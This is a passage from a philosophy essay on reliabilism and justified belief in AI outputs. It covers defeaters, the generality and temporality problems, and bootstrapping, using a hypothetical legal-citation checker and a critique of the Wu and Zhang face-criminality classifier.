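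Philosophers distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false, such as a news report that the president is in Ohio. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the belief's grounds are a poor guide to the truth. Norman, Truetemp and the lawyer all have undercutting defeaters. The lawyer knows that AI systems have invented cases and that unidentified software can be badly made or malicious. If she then sees an independently checked record of 10,000 rulings, the record defeats her defeater, and she can believe the label again.

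Beddor tests the diagnosis with a baby Norman, who has the same power but hasn't lived long enough to expect any evidence of it. The baby believes through clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. Beddor is inclined to think the baby is justified, or at least epistemically better off than the adult. Oddly, this implies that a child who has never heard that chatbots make things up could be justified in believing an accurate one when her better-informed mother is not. A reliabilist can accept that, because people often lose justification when they learn something and regain it when they learn more. But anyone who thinks the baby is unjustified will need more than defeaters to explain why.

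Reliabilists also have to say what a defeater is without assuming the idea of justification. In 1979, Goldman proposed that a belief is defeated if the believer had another reliable process available that would have led her to give up the belief if she had used it as well. This gives the right result in simple cases. Someone who sees a red sculpture, and then hears from a museum attendant that it is white and lit by red lights, could have given up her belief that it is red by trusting the attendant.

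But suppose the curator adds that the attendant is thinking of a different exhibit. The visitor should now be able to believe her eyes again, yet trusting the attendant is still a generally reliable process that she could have used, so Goldman's test still counts her belief as defeated. The test may also miss some defeaters. In another of Beddor's examples, Clarence hears from Masha that his department will be hiring, and then from Victor that the search is off. Both are generally reliable, but Clarence hates Victor so much that nothing could make him believe what Victor says. If no process available to Clarence would change his mind, the test counts his belief that the department will be hiring as undefeated because of his prejudice. The test would protect the beliefs of a developer who refused to believe any outside critic in the same way.

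### Adding evidence

Norman's belief might be unjustified because he has no evidence for it. Juan Comesaña proposed in 2010 that a justified belief must come from a reliable process and be based on some evidence the believer has. Norman's belief just pops into his head, so it fails the second condition.

But we can easily give Norman something that looks like evidence, such as a distinctive ringing in his ears with each hunch. Lyons, in *Goldman on Evidence and Reliability*, makes the same change to Truetemp, whose surgeons now arrange for him to hear a tone that rises and falls with the temperature. The tone is a reliable sign and he bases his belief on it, but he has no idea that it is connected to the temperature, and he seems as unjustified as before. He would be justified if he had good reason to believe in the connection. Lyons concludes that Truetemp needs a supporting belief, and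 that extra sensations don't help.

Another of Lyons's examples resembles the case of an opaque AI system. Sarah knows that Sacagawea joined the Lewis and Clark expedition in November 1804 and had a six-month-old baby in August 1805. Most people could work out from this that Sacagawea was pregnant when she joined. Surgeons have secretly altered Sarah's brain so that it works this out unconsciously and gives her only the conclusion. Sarah has no beliefs about when the baby was born or how long pregnancy lasts. The process is as reliable as the ordinary one, but Lyons thinks her belief is unjustified, because for normal humans some beliefs need the support of other beliefs.

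"This citation is genuine" looks like one of them. Nobody can tell from a case name alone whether the case exists, so the lawyer needs some supporting belief about the label. Some evidential requirements are less demanding. As Plantinga reports, William Alston required a believer to have fairly direct access to the ground of her belief, but not to the fact that this ground is a reliable sign of the truth. The word "genuine" on the screen and Truetemp's tone would both meet Alston's requirement.

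A simple way to combine the theories is to require both a reliable process and support from the believer's total evidence. This handles all three cases, since the total evidence of Norman, Truetemp and the lawyer includes good reasons for doubt. Beddor objects that this view still faces evidentialism's problem of explaining what evidence and support are, and he offers two alternatives.

One is Reasons Reliabilism. A mental state gives someone a provisional reason for a belief if she has a reliable process available that would lead from that state to the belief. Defeaters are themselves reasons of this sort, and a belief is justified when its reasons survive every round of defeat. Take the lawyer after she has seen the record:

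1. The label gives her a reason to believe that the citation is genuine.
2. Her knowledge that AI systems invent cases undercuts that reason.
3. The checked record of 10,000 rulings undercuts her doubt.

Before she saw the record, the doubt stood and she was unjustified. Nothing defeats the record, so it removes the doubt, and the label counts as a reason again. Norman's hunch likewise gives him a provisional reason, but his failure to notice any sign of clairvoyance undercuts it. The theory also explains why the museum visitor can trust her eyes again after hearing from the curator.

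Beddor's other proposal, Credal Reliabilism, concerns credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. A credence is accurate when it is close to 1 for a truth or close to 0 for a falsehood, and a reliable process is one whose credences tend to be accurate. A common measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, the squared distance between the credence and the truth value, so lower is better. Suppose the lawyer sees the label "fabricated", which was right for 190 citations out of 680. If she always responded with a credence of 0.95, the system's overall accuracy, her average score would be

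(190 × 0.05² + 490 × 0.95²) / 680 ≈ 0.65

If she also took into account how rare fabrications are and settled on 0.28, it would be

(190 × 0.72² + 490 × 0.28²) / 680 ≈ 0.20

Using more of her evidence makes a thinker more accurate. Beddor draws on a proof by Briggs and Pettigrew that, under certain assumptions about scoring, any plan for revising credences that doesn't update on one's total evidence is less accurate than some plan that does. Beddor suggests that Norman is unjustified because Norman ignores evidence he could have used, and so does not use the most reliable process available to him.

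This works less well for Norman than for the lawyer. Norman's hunches are always right, so his credences would become less accurate if he took account of the evidence against clairvoyance. Beddor could reply that the process should also be judged over other situations, in which people who trust such hunches are mostly wrong, but then the verdict would depend heavily on which situations count. Reasons Reliabilism gives clearer answers about Norman, Truetemp and the lawyer, and it is the better guide for someone using an opaque system. It implies that reliability is not enough for an adult who has ordinary reasons for doubt, and that evidence of reliability can supply the missing justification.

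### The Great Pumpkin

The second complaint, that anyone can defend anything by claiming a reliable source, has a well-known parallel in the philosophy of religion. In *Reason and Belief in God* (1983), Plantinga argued that belief in God can be properly basic, meaning rational without resting on other beliefs, much as a memory of breakfast is. He then raised the objection that if belief in God can be basic, so can Linus's belief, in the comic strip *Peanuts*, that the Great Pumpkin returns every Halloween.

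Plantinga replied that people can reject one test for basic beliefs without accepting every belief as basic. Just as they can recognize nonsense verse without a theory of meaning, they can start from clear examples of basic and non-basic beliefs and work towards a test. He added that, according to Calvin, God gave humans a natural tendency to believe in him, whereas there is no Great Pumpkin and no natural tendency to believe in one.

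The atheist philosopher Michael Martin objected in 1990 that if each community may start from its own examples, believers in voodoo can defend their beliefs in the same way. Plantinga called this objection "Son of Great Pumpkin" and answered it in *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000). By then he was arguing that if Christianity is true, Christian belief probably has warrant, because God would probably have given people a way to know about him. He allowed that followers of other theistic religions could probably make a similar claim, but denied that voodooists or believers in a flat earth could. In *Voodoo Epistemology*, Keith DeRose doubted that people with bizarre beliefs could be so easily denied this strategy.

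Plantinga's argument has the same structure as the claim "if this process is reliable, the beliefs it produces are justified", though he was not defending process reliabilism, which he thought left out proper function. Someone can accept that claim without accepting that the process is reliable. A vendor whose program flips a coin for every citation could truthfully tell his customers that they would be justified in believing it if it were reliable, but the program is unreliable, so they are not justified. Reliabilism can be stricter than some internalist theories, since it counts a sincere believer in the Great Pumpkin as unjustified if his belief came from an unreliable source, however well it fits his experiences and other beliefs.

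So reliabilism doesn't make every belief justified, or give everyone the right to claim reliability. Martin and DeRose are still right that a defence anyone can copy gives a listener no reason to prefer one speaker to another. An honest vendor and the vendor with the coin can both say "our process is reliable", but the lawyer can tell them apart by looking up a sample of citations. Christians and voodooists have no comparable test that both sides would accept.

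### The face classifier

A measured score can also fail to show that a system is reliable. One example is the 2016 program, criticized by Durán, that sorted photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Its developers, Wu and Zhang, trained four kinds of classifier on 1,856 ID photos of Chinese men. In their original paper, reprinted with a reply to critics in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016), they claimed that the results established that inferring criminality from faces is valid.

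Their best classifier, a neural network, classified 89.51% of the photos correctly. The 95% that Durán reports comes from a different measure, the area under the ROC curve, which was 0.954. This is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen "criminal" photo a higher score than a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one. Since 1,126 of the photos were in the non-criminal group, a program that always answered "non-criminal" would have been right about 61% of the time.

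To check whether the network had merely overfitted a small sample, Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained it again. Its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than chance. They took this as evidence that overfitting did not explain the original result.

However, the control cannot show what the network had learned, because random labels break every connection between the photos and the labels, including irrelevant ones. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical dataset in which all the criminals wear black hats and everyone else wears white ones. A program that detected only hats could score 100%. Shuffling the labels would lower its score to about 50%, just as it would for a program that could really recognize criminals. Passing the control is therefore no evidence that the network was responding to criminality rather than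 to something like hats.

In this study, the source of the photos may have played the role of the hats. The non-criminal photos came from the internet, and Wu and Zhang say that organizations such as real estate companies and law firms had taken most of them for their websites. The criminal photos were government ID portraits supplied or published by the police. Bowyer and colleagues point out that any consistent difference between these sources would match the labels perfectly, and that a neural network will pick it up. Wu and Zhang reply that they cropped the images to the face, which removed the collars critics had noticed, and took steps to counter differences in cameras and image compression. But they had no data on the men's socioeconomic status, and they expected the accuracy to drop if they could control for it. They had not controlled for faint expressions either. Their Chinese students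 and colleagues thought the typical non-criminal faces looked somewhat more relaxed, as one might expect in portraits for company websites.

Bowyer and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,721 police mugshots and 1,721 face photos from a standard collection. A simple classifier using crude image features could accurately tell which collection a photo came from. This shows that a high score at separating two collections is weak evidence that a classifier can detect criminality, though it doesn't prove that Wu and Zhang's network worked the same way.

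The labels were doubtful as well. The paper's summary describes the criminal group as convicted criminals, but 330 of the 730 men were wanted suspects, and the paper's counts of violent and non-violent offenders add up to 771. Courts also convict some innocent people, and nobody had verified that the other 1,126 men had never committed a crime. Wu and Zhang later called treating convictions as the truth "a serious oversight". Bowyer and colleagues think the problem is more basic. They imagine photos of one man before he thinks of a crime, while he is planning it, after he commits it, after his conviction and after his release. Any rule for labeling these photos implies something implausible, such as that a guilty verdict changes a man's face or that some people are born criminals.

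Even if the network's error rates had held for Chinese men in general, most of the men it flagged would have been innocent. Wu and Zhang did this calculation themselves. They assumed that the network flags 89% of criminals and 7% of other men, and that 0.36% of men are criminals:

(0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 0.044

A flagged man would therefore have a 4.4% chance of being a criminal. They offered this figure to calm their critics, and said they strongly opposed any practical use of the method.

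Durán concludes that nobody could be justified in believing that a man is a criminal from his face alone, however accurate the network was. He compares the network to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions well but was wrong about how they move. Ptolemy's success still gave people good reason to believe his predictions, if not his explanation, so the comparison doesn't quite support Durán. Similarly, if a network could pick out criminals among new people photographed under the same conditions as everyone else, a reliabilist would have to take its classifications seriously. Users would still start with a defeater, like Norman's, because scientists long ago rejected the idea that criminals have distinctive faces. Only a very good record could overcome that defeater. Wu and Zhang had no such record, because the 89.51% measured only how well the network separated two sets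 of photos, and nobody had measured how well it judged people.

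## Which process is the one whose reliability counts?

Wu and Zhang treated a score for sorting photographs as evidence about recognizing criminals. Any claim of reliability can go wrong in the same way, because the claim depends on which type of process the score describes. The difficulty of choosing that type is called the generality problem, and it is one of the most serious problems for reliabilism.

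### Smith's maple tree

Conee and Feldman gave the problem its standard form in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). In their example, Smith, who has good eyesight and knows trees well, looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple. She is clearly justified in believing that there is a maple near the house. A reliabilist says this is because a reliable type of process produced her belief, but the process in her eyes and brain belongs to many types.

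One such type is forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. Another is judging that a maple is near because something looks like a maple, which is much more reliable. A third is identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable, although the obstruction here is a transparent window. Conee and Feldman argue that until reliabilists say which type counts, their theory is "radically incomplete" and implies nothing about whether Smith is justified.

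They set three requirements for a solution:

- It must be principled. Someone who explains each horse race by saying that "the suitable type of horse" won, and works out what was suitable after seeing the result, has explained nothing.
- It must classify beliefs defensibly, so that the reliability of the chosen types plausibly matches how justified the beliefs are.
- It must stay true to the spirit of reliabilism. A theory with only two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", might give good results, but it would be evidentialism under another name.

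Feldman described two ways to choose a process type badly, as Dutant and Olsson recount in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (2013). A type so narrow that it produces only one belief is perfectly reliable if that belief is true and perfectly unreliable if it is false. A type that is too broad groups together beliefs that plainly differ in how justified they are.

### One verdict, four scores

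Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 citations in the system's record were to rulings of federal appellate courts and 1,000 were to rulings of state trial courts, and that the system was right about 8,820 of the federal citations (98%) and 680 of the state ones (68%). Its overall accuracy is still 95%, but the state citations, a tenth of the total, account for 320 of the 500 errors.

The lawyer can also see which label she has been given. Suppose that fabrications make up 2% of both groups, and that the system misses one in twenty of them in both. The record then divides as follows:

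| | All rulings correct | "Fabricated" labels correct | "Genuine" labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal appellate | 8,820 of 9,000 (98%) | 171 of 342 (50%) | 8,649 of 8,658 (99.9%) |
| State trial court | 680 of 1,000 (68%) | 19 of 338 (5.6%) | 661 of 662 (99.8%) |
| All citations | 9,500 of 10,000 (95%) | 190 of 680 (28%) | 9,310 of 9,320 (99.9%) |

Suppose the system labels a state trial-court citation "fabricated". The reliability of that verdict depends on which group of verdicts we count it in. The system is right in 95% of all its verdicts, 68% of those on state trial-court citations, 28% of its "fabricated" labels, and under 6% of its "fabricated" labels on state trial-court citations. A vendor could accurately quote the first figure and a critic the last.

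A narrower type can also be more reliable. If the system had labeled the same citation "genuine", the four figures would have been 95%, 68%, 99.9% and 99.8%. The lawyer who learned only that the citation came from a state trial court would trust a "genuine" label too little and a "fabricated" label too much.

### Everyday types and natural kinds

Goldman's original examples, such as careful perception and wishful thinking, suggest that the right types of process are those named in ordinary language. Conee and Feldman object that ordinary language names too many. The process that produced Smith's belief was a visual process, a tree-identifying process, a daytime process and an indoor process, all familiar categories. Beliefs within one such category also differ in how justified they are. Smith can tell from a hasty glance that there is a tree in the yard, but not how many leaves it has.

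Alston suggested that each belief-forming process belongs to something like a natural kind, a category fundamental to what it is. Being human is fundamental to a person in this way, unlike weighing more than ten pounds. Conee and Feldman reply that the sciences classify the same process in several ways. When someone recognizes a face, the process is electrochemical, organic, perceptual, visual and a case of facial recognition. Alston's fuller proposal selects the most specific psychologically realistic kind, but Conee and Feldman object that reliabilists are supposed to have much broader types in mind.

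They concluded that the prospects for a solution were "worse than bleak". Several philosophers have since tried to prove them wrong.

### Letting statistics choose

James Beebe proposed a two-step method in 2004. The first step requires all runs of the relevant type to solve the same information-processing problem, by the same algorithm, on systems with the same basic capacities. This excludes types as vague as "using one's eyes", but it leaves far too many others, because any type that passes the test also passes when restricted to, say, runs on Wednesdays.

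Beebe's second step removes these pointless restrictions. A condition C is statistically relevant to a type T if it changes the chance of a true output:

P(true | T and C) ≠ P(true | T)

A type is homogeneous if no relevant condition divides it further, and the type that counts is the broadest homogeneous one that includes the run. For the citation system, the kind of court is relevant because it changes the reliability (0.68 versus 0.95). The label is also relevant, but the day of the week presumably isn't. The method therefore narrows the type from "rulings by this system" to something like "'fabricated' labels on state trial-court citations", as a careful lawyer would.

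Dutant and Olsson prove that the method cannot stop there. Any type with both true and false outputs can be divided into the true ones and the false ones. The 338 "fabricated" labels on state citations, for example, divide into 19 true outputs and 319 false ones. The chance of truth is 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, so the division is statistically relevant and the original type was not homogeneous. Beebe's method therefore selects either no type at all, or a perfectly reliable type for every true belief and a perfectly unreliable type for every false one. In the second case, a belief counts as reliably formed exactly when it is true, so lucky guesses would be justified and nobody could have a justified false belief.

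Dutant and Olsson then try to repair the method. They first count a condition as relevant only if it moves the truth ratio across the reliability threshold. But an unreliable type with even one true output still contains an all-true group above the threshold, so the same collapse occurs. Requiring a minimum change in the ratio doesn't help either. A mixed type's ratio is always at least 0.5 away from either 0 or 1, so either the all-false or the all-true group will meet any minimum below 0.5.

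Another repair, borrowed from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, excludes any condition that we can determine only by looking at the outcome. This blocks the division into true and false outputs. But suppose Smith is careless and calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. When she is near maples, she is right much more often than usual. "Near maples" doesn't mention whether she is right, so the method can restrict the type to such cases, and her careless procedure then counts as reliable. Similarly, the program that always prints "genuine" would count as reliable in the office of a lawyer who never cites a case she hasn't read.

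Dutant and Olsson argue that the repaired method calculates how likely this particular output is to be true, given all the circumstances, which is different from how well someone formed the belief. Both matter in the citation case, because a lawyer deciding whether to file wants to know how likely the citation is to be genuine, while a firm deciding whether to buy the software wants to know whether it can detect fabrications.

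In *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, Kampa keeps Beebe's method but restricts the divisions it can make. A narrower type can replace a broader one only if it differs in the problem solved, the procedure used or the kind of system that uses it. Suppose a type has five runs that are alike in all three respects, and three of the five outputs are true. Kampa's rule keeps the runs together, so the type's reliability is 0.6.

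Kampa's rule seems to leave out the surroundings. Perception is more reliable in good light than in the dark, even with the same procedure. Kampa replies that inputs partly define a problem and different surroundings supply different inputs, so seeing in good light and seeing in the dark are different problems. But it is unclear how finely this reply divides problems. If new inputs make a new problem, then federal and state citations pose different problems, and perhaps every citation poses its own. Tolly (2019) argues in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem* that, depending on how one reads it, Kampa's rule either makes process types far too narrow or leaves it unclear what reliabilism implies.

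### Algorithm and parameters

Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, looks to psychology for the types of process. For him, an algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting from inputs to outputs. To multiply two numbers, one person might look up the answer in a huge table, another might add the first number to itself repeatedly, and a third might use the digit-by-digit method taught in school. Psychologists already investigate which algorithms people use. They have evidence that people use one process to recognize faces and another to recognize other objects, but none of them thinks that recognizing a ukulele takes a different process from recognizing a candle.

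Algorithms are too broad to determine how justified a belief is, because someone may follow the same reasoning steps when drunk as when sober. Lyons therefore adds parameters, which are general psychological variables that systematically affect processing over a wide range of inputs. His examples include attention, mood and the contrast of the image on the retina. Two runs belong to the same type if they have the same complete algorithm and the same parameter values. A parameter need not affect reliability. Large numbers slow down a person who multiplies by repeated addition, but they needn't make the answer less accurate.

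This avoids the collapse that made Beebe's method fail. Whether an output is true has no effect on the processing that produced it, so truth cannot be a parameter. The drawback is that the types are very narrow and unlike the ones people use in everyday life.

Lyons was writing about human minds. To apply his scheme to a language model, we have to decide which parts of the system belong to the algorithm, which are parameters and which are inputs. Suppose the citation system is built on a language model.

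The model's weights are the numbers its developer adjusted during training. Engineers call them parameters, but in Lyons's sense they are better treated as part of the algorithm, because they largely determine how the model predicts what comes after a piece of text. A description that omitted the weights would cover both a good citation checker and a useless one, and Lyons wants to rule out types like that. That is a reason to say that two versions of a model have different algorithms, even though they perform the same operations on different numbers.

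The citation in the prompt is an input. The standing instructions that the vendor places before every citation work like a parameter, because they stay the same from run to run and influence how the model handles each one. Sampling settings are also parameters. The best known is temperature, which controls how often the model picks a continuation other than the most probable one. Unless the temperature is very low, the model may give different rulings on the same citation.

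Using a tool changes the algorithm the system follows. It takes different steps when it searches the database than when the model answers from its weights alone, even if it prints the same line about a database check both times. The 95% might be an average over both kinds of run. If so, finding out whether the system opened the database for a ruling also shows which type of process produced that ruling.

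It is harder to tell whether citations to state and federal rulings come from different processes. If the system guesses when a search fails, and searches for state trial-court rulings often fail, then many state citations come from a different algorithm than the federal ones. But the system may follow the same steps every time and the database may have fewer state rulings. Then the process is the same, and the difference lies in what Lyons calls the environment, which he treats as a separate problem. The figures of 98% and 68% are compatible with both possibilities, so an auditor would have to look at what the system did.

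### How people sort processes

People seem to identify the relevant process without any of this theory. If asked how Smith knows about the maple, most people will say that she saw it. In *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, Olsson (2016) argues that reliabilists can use these ordinary categories if people generally agree on how to classify such processes.

Some evidence suggests that people tend to choose the same descriptions. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found that people strongly prefer words at a middle level of generality, such as "dog" over "animal" or "labrador". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, between 530 and 533 of 540 responses in one of their studies used the same middle-level word for an object. In 2013 Martin Jönsson showed people film clips of characters reaching conclusions and asked how the characters had reached them.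 His subjects tended to choose the same verbs. Their estimates of the processes' reliability also correlated with their judgments of whether the characters were justified.

Olsson had proposed a similar experiment with two groups. One would watch about twenty episodes, such as a woman looking at a tree in daylight, and judge whether each person's belief was justified. The other would judge whether each person had formed the belief reliably. He takes Conee and Feldman to predict that the second group would disagree among themselves, because they would have no rule for choosing a type of process. Jönsson's results count against that prediction.

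This is good evidence that reliabilism fits the ordinary concept of justification, but it is less useful to the lawyer. Most people would probably say that she came to believe a citation was fabricated because the software told her, and that description leads back to the 95% figure. Olsson says that reliabilism was never meant as a practical method for deciding who is justified, so its failure to provide one is no objection to the theory. An auditor, however, needs such a method.

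### Does everyone have the problem?

Juan Comesaña argued in 2006 that the generality problem affects every theory of justified belief. Evidentialists have to explain what it is for a belief to be based on evidence, and he argued that they will face the same problem or a very similar one when they do. If evidentialists can take basing for granted, reliabilists can too. He then used basing to define the relevant type of process as forming a belief with a certain content on the basis of certain evidence.

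Comesaña's proposal works fairly well for the lawyer. She believes "this citation is fabricated" because the screen says so, and the 28% figure applies to beliefs based on that evidence. But her evidence also includes the name of the court, and if her belief is based on that too, the figure is 5.6%. Someone still has to decide how fully to describe her evidence. *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* argues that the proposal fails, that evidentialism faces no parallel difficulty, and that the generality problem therefore remains a reason to prefer evidentialism.

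Michael Bishop's 2010 argument is harder for an evidentialist to avoid in the citation case. He points out that people can justify a belief by reflecting that they formed it through a reliable kind of reasoning. Anyone whose theory allows this has to specify which kind of reasoning they mean. An evidentialist lawyer who defends the system's ruling by citing its record is making this sort of argument, so she has to choose between the 95% and the other figures, even if evidentialism as a theory avoids the problem.

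Goldman later replied that nobody needs to find a single correct type of process. In his example, Henry watches his friend Geraldine make more than 80% of her basketball shots with roughly the same technique each time. Henry can't specify how she grips the ball or chooses her angle, but he can conclude that she is using some fairly reliable process.

Henry's conclusion is reasonable for the shots he has watched. If 90% of them were from close range, he would know little about how well she shoots from a distance, and her overall percentage would not reveal this gap. The citation system has the same problem because 90% of its record is federal.

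Dutant and Olsson concede that, strictly speaking, it would be enough to find a class of types that are either all reliable or all unreliable. Suppose the lawyer needs a truth ratio of at least 90%. A "genuine" label on a federal appellate citation belongs to types with ratios of 95%, 98% and 99.9%, so she can rely on it without deciding which type counts. For a "fabricated" label on a state trial-court citation, the ratios range from 95% to under 6%, so she has to decide.

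### Over which cases?

After choosing a process type, we still have to decide which of its possible runs count toward the ratio. Conee and Feldman use Alston's formula, under which a process type is reliable if it would yield mostly truths over a wide range of situations "of the sort we typically encounter".

Image classifiers are a reason not to make this range too wide. A classifier accepts any grid of pixels, and most possible grids look like static. It may recognize a school bus on the road but mistake an overturned one for a snowplow. Almost any classifier is unreliable over all possible inputs, but people can surely learn something from a good one used on the kind of image for which it works. Likewise, nobody cares what the citation system would output for random strings of letters. It therefore makes sense to measure reliability over inputs similar to the one in question, and over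 cases where the system gave the same answer or should have given it. The cases where it should have given that answer matter because a check limited to flagged citations would miss the fabrications the system let through.

The range can also be too narrow. A child who multiplies by adding gets 2 × 2 right, but that doesn't make adding a reliable way to multiply 2 by 2. To avoid this, whoever sets the range must do so without looking at where the process succeeds.

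A different mix of cases changes the ratio even if the software stays the same. If a share *s* of a firm's citations are to state trial courts, and the rest are to federal appellate courts, the expected accuracy is

0.98 × (1 − s) + 0.68 × s

When *s* is 0.1, as in the record, this gives 0.95. A firm whose citations were half state and half federal could expect 0.83, and one that cited only state trial courts, 0.68. The vendor's 95% applies only to customers whose work resembles the record.

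In the new evil demon problem, which several philosophers raised in the 1980s, people have exactly the same experiences as we do, but a demon produces them and nothing these people seem to see is there. Their perceptual processes are unreliable, so their beliefs are unjustified according to simple reliabilism. But they respond to the same experiences in the same way as we do, so it is natural to think that their beliefs are as justified as ours.

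Some reliabilists answer that "reliable" can be read in two ways here. The victims' processes are reliable relative to our world but not relative to theirs, so the victims are justified in one sense but not in the other. Others deny that the victims are justified, though their beliefs may still be blameless. Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is what she knows, so the victims have less evidence than we do because they know less.

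In a software version of the demon case, an intruder replaces the citation database with one full of invented cases. The screen looks the same, and the lawyer goes on believing the "genuine" labels. The system is still reliable relative to the conditions of the original test, but not relative to present ones. A disciplinary panel deciding whether to blame her might care about its reliability under the test conditions, but its present unreliability will harm her client. An auditor can report the reliability measured in the test and name the conditions it depended on, such as an intact database, so that somebody can check whether they still hold.

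A third answer is to judge a process by its reliability under normal conditions. Perception normally operates without demons, so it counts as reliable even for a demon's victims. Jarrett Leplin goes further and calls a process reliable only if it would never produce false beliefs under normal conditions. The citation system fails that standard even on federal appellate cases, and almost any useful software would fail it too.

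"Normal" is also hard to define for an AI system. It could mean conditions like those in the training data, those the designers had in mind or those in which customers use the product. These might all differ. For example, a vendor could train a model mostly on federal cases, intend it for every American court and sell it to a firm whose normal cases are in state trial courts, where the system does worst.

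### At what time?

Weather forecasters are right more often than they used to be, but they may be right less often if the climate becomes more erratic. In *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, Frise (2017) asks which period determines whether a forecast made today comes from a reliable process. He calls this the temporality problem and considers five answers.

Suppose that after the system's first 10,000 rulings the vendor replaces the model overnight without telling anyone. The new version is right only 70% of the time, and its first 1,000 rulings include 700 correct ones. Suppose also that a process needs a truth ratio of at least 90% to count as reliable, and that for the moment we treat both versions as one process. Frise's five accounts then give these results:

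| Account | What must be good enough | Is the system reliable after 11,000 rulings? |
|---|---|---|
| Enduring | The record to date, at every point in the process's life | No, and it never was, if it carries on at 70% |
| Opportune | The total record at one chosen time | Yes, if that time is now (92.7%) |
| Period | The record within one fixed period | Yes, if the period ended before the update (95%) |
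| Historical | The record to date | Yes (92.7%) |
| Proximate | The record around the time in question | No, if we count only recent rulings (70%) |

The record to date is the figure vendors are most likely to publish, and it changes slowly after an update. It would fall to 90% only after the new version had made 2,500 rulings, 750 of them wrong. The enduring account has the opposite fault, because it implies that the system was unreliable in its first week because of an update nobody had yet written. Frise argues that every plausible choice of period has implausible implications for some beliefs. *Does reliabilism have a temporality problem?* replies that his argument depends on controversial premises and gives no new reason to reject reliabilism.

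Someone deciding whether to trust today's ruling should prefer the proximate account, because it is the only one of the five guaranteed to reflect how the system performs now. But a short period contains few rulings, so the resulting figures are imprecise.

For software, choosing the right process type solves part of the problem. If the weights are part of the algorithm, the update created a new process, and the old version's 9,500 correct rulings don't belong to the new one's record. But other things can change while the algorithm stays the same. The database may fall behind, courts may change how they number cases, or newer chatbots may invent more plausible citations. These cases support Frise's claim that the temporality and generality problems are distinct, since we could describe the process perfectly and still not know which months to count.

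Changes to the system can also affect whether earlier beliefs stay justified. Suppose the system ruled on a citation at noon and the vendor replaced the model at midnight. On one view that Frise describes, a belief stays justified only while its source stays reliable, so the lawyer would lose her justification at midnight. On another view, the belief stays justified if its source was reliable when she formed it. The second view suits software better, because the update does not make the old version's ruling any less likely to be true. To apply this view, the lawyer needs to know which version made each ruling.

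It can also be unclear when a process began. Weatherson (2012), in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, points out that a belief may be the end of several overlapping processes of different lengths, which may differ in reliability. The lawyer's belief is the end of a process that began when she read the label, a longer one that began when the software received the citation, and one longer still that began when somebody compiled the database.

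### Fixing the types in advance

An auditor can make progress without solving any of these problems. Lyons describes the suspicion that reliabilists first decide whether a belief is justified and then pick a process type with a suitable ratio of true to false beliefs. Vendors and critics of an AI system can do the same, and they have stronger motives. With enough ways to divide a system's record, someone will always be able to find a flattering one. For example, if 95% of a system's rulings were correct and its vendor divided 10,000 of them at random into 1,000 groups of ten, about 600 of the groups would contain no errors (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60).

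The remedy is to write down the types before seeing any results. For the citation system, the description would give the version of the weights, the standing instructions, the sampling settings, and the database and how the system uses it. It would also state the range, including the courts, the share of citations from each, and the dates. If any of these later changed, the figures would describe a different process or range from the current one, and somebody would have to show that they still applied.

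The auditor should also choose several types in advance and report a figure for each. Dutant and Olsson mention a philosophical precedent, Mark Wunderlich's 2003 proposal that a belief's justification depends on a whole list of reliability values, one for each possible type. No audit could report every type, so the list should cover differences that users can see before relying on a ruling, such as the court and the label, because users can act on them. It should also cover differences that engineers have reason to think affect the processing, such as whether the database search succeeded, even if users can't yet see them. The vendor could show users whether the search succeeded by printing this beside the ruling.

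If all the figures are high enough for the intended use, the user does not need to choose among them. If only some are, she should normally use the figure for the narrowest type she can recognize that contains enough cases to measure. A lawyer with a "fabricated" label on a state trial-court citation should therefore use the figure of 19 correct labels out of 338.

The list will sometimes omit a difference that matters. For example, the auditor may notice only after seeing the results that most of the state errors involve unpublished rulings. She should report this pattern, disclose when she found it, and test it on citations other than those in which she found it.

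## Can a system prove its own reliability?

To measure the system's reliability on any type of ruling, an auditor has to find out which rulings were correct. Looking up thousands of citations by hand is slow, and having the system check itself would be much faster. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought such a check useless. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he compared it to asking a man whether he is honest, when the man will say yes either way.

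### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Some self-checks look more respectable than that. In 2000 Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her car's fuel gauge reads. The gauge is in fact reliable, but she has never looked into this and has no evidence either way. One day she reasons:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the reading matches what is in the tank.

She does this on many other days, with the gauge at various levels, and then continues:

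4. Every time I have looked, the reading has matched the tank.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

Roxanne has learned nothing about whether the gauge is reliable, since she never checked the tank with a dipstick. But Titelbaum explains in *Tell Me You Love Me* why a simple reliabilist has to accept every step of her reasoning. Step 1 comes from eyesight, which is reliable. Step 2 comes from believing the gauge, which is also reliable, and Goldman's theory doesn't require her to know that it is. Steps 3 and 4 follow from beliefs she is justified in holding, and step 5 generalizes from a large sample. Vogel called this procedure bootstrapping and concluded that a theory that allows it must be wrong.

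A reliabilist might blame the generalization in step 5, but Titelbaum answers with a version that doesn't need it. If Roxanne already knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, a single glance lets her "discover" that it is always right. A reliabilist also can't easily say that she has a defeater, because she lacks only evidence about the gauge, and reliabilism implies that she doesn't need any.

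A lawyer could do the same with the citation system. Each time it labels a citation, she believes the label and records that the system was right. After 10,000 labels, her records show 100% accuracy, although 500 of the labels were wrong. A program that chose labels by flipping a coin would also score 100% by this method.

### Easy knowledge

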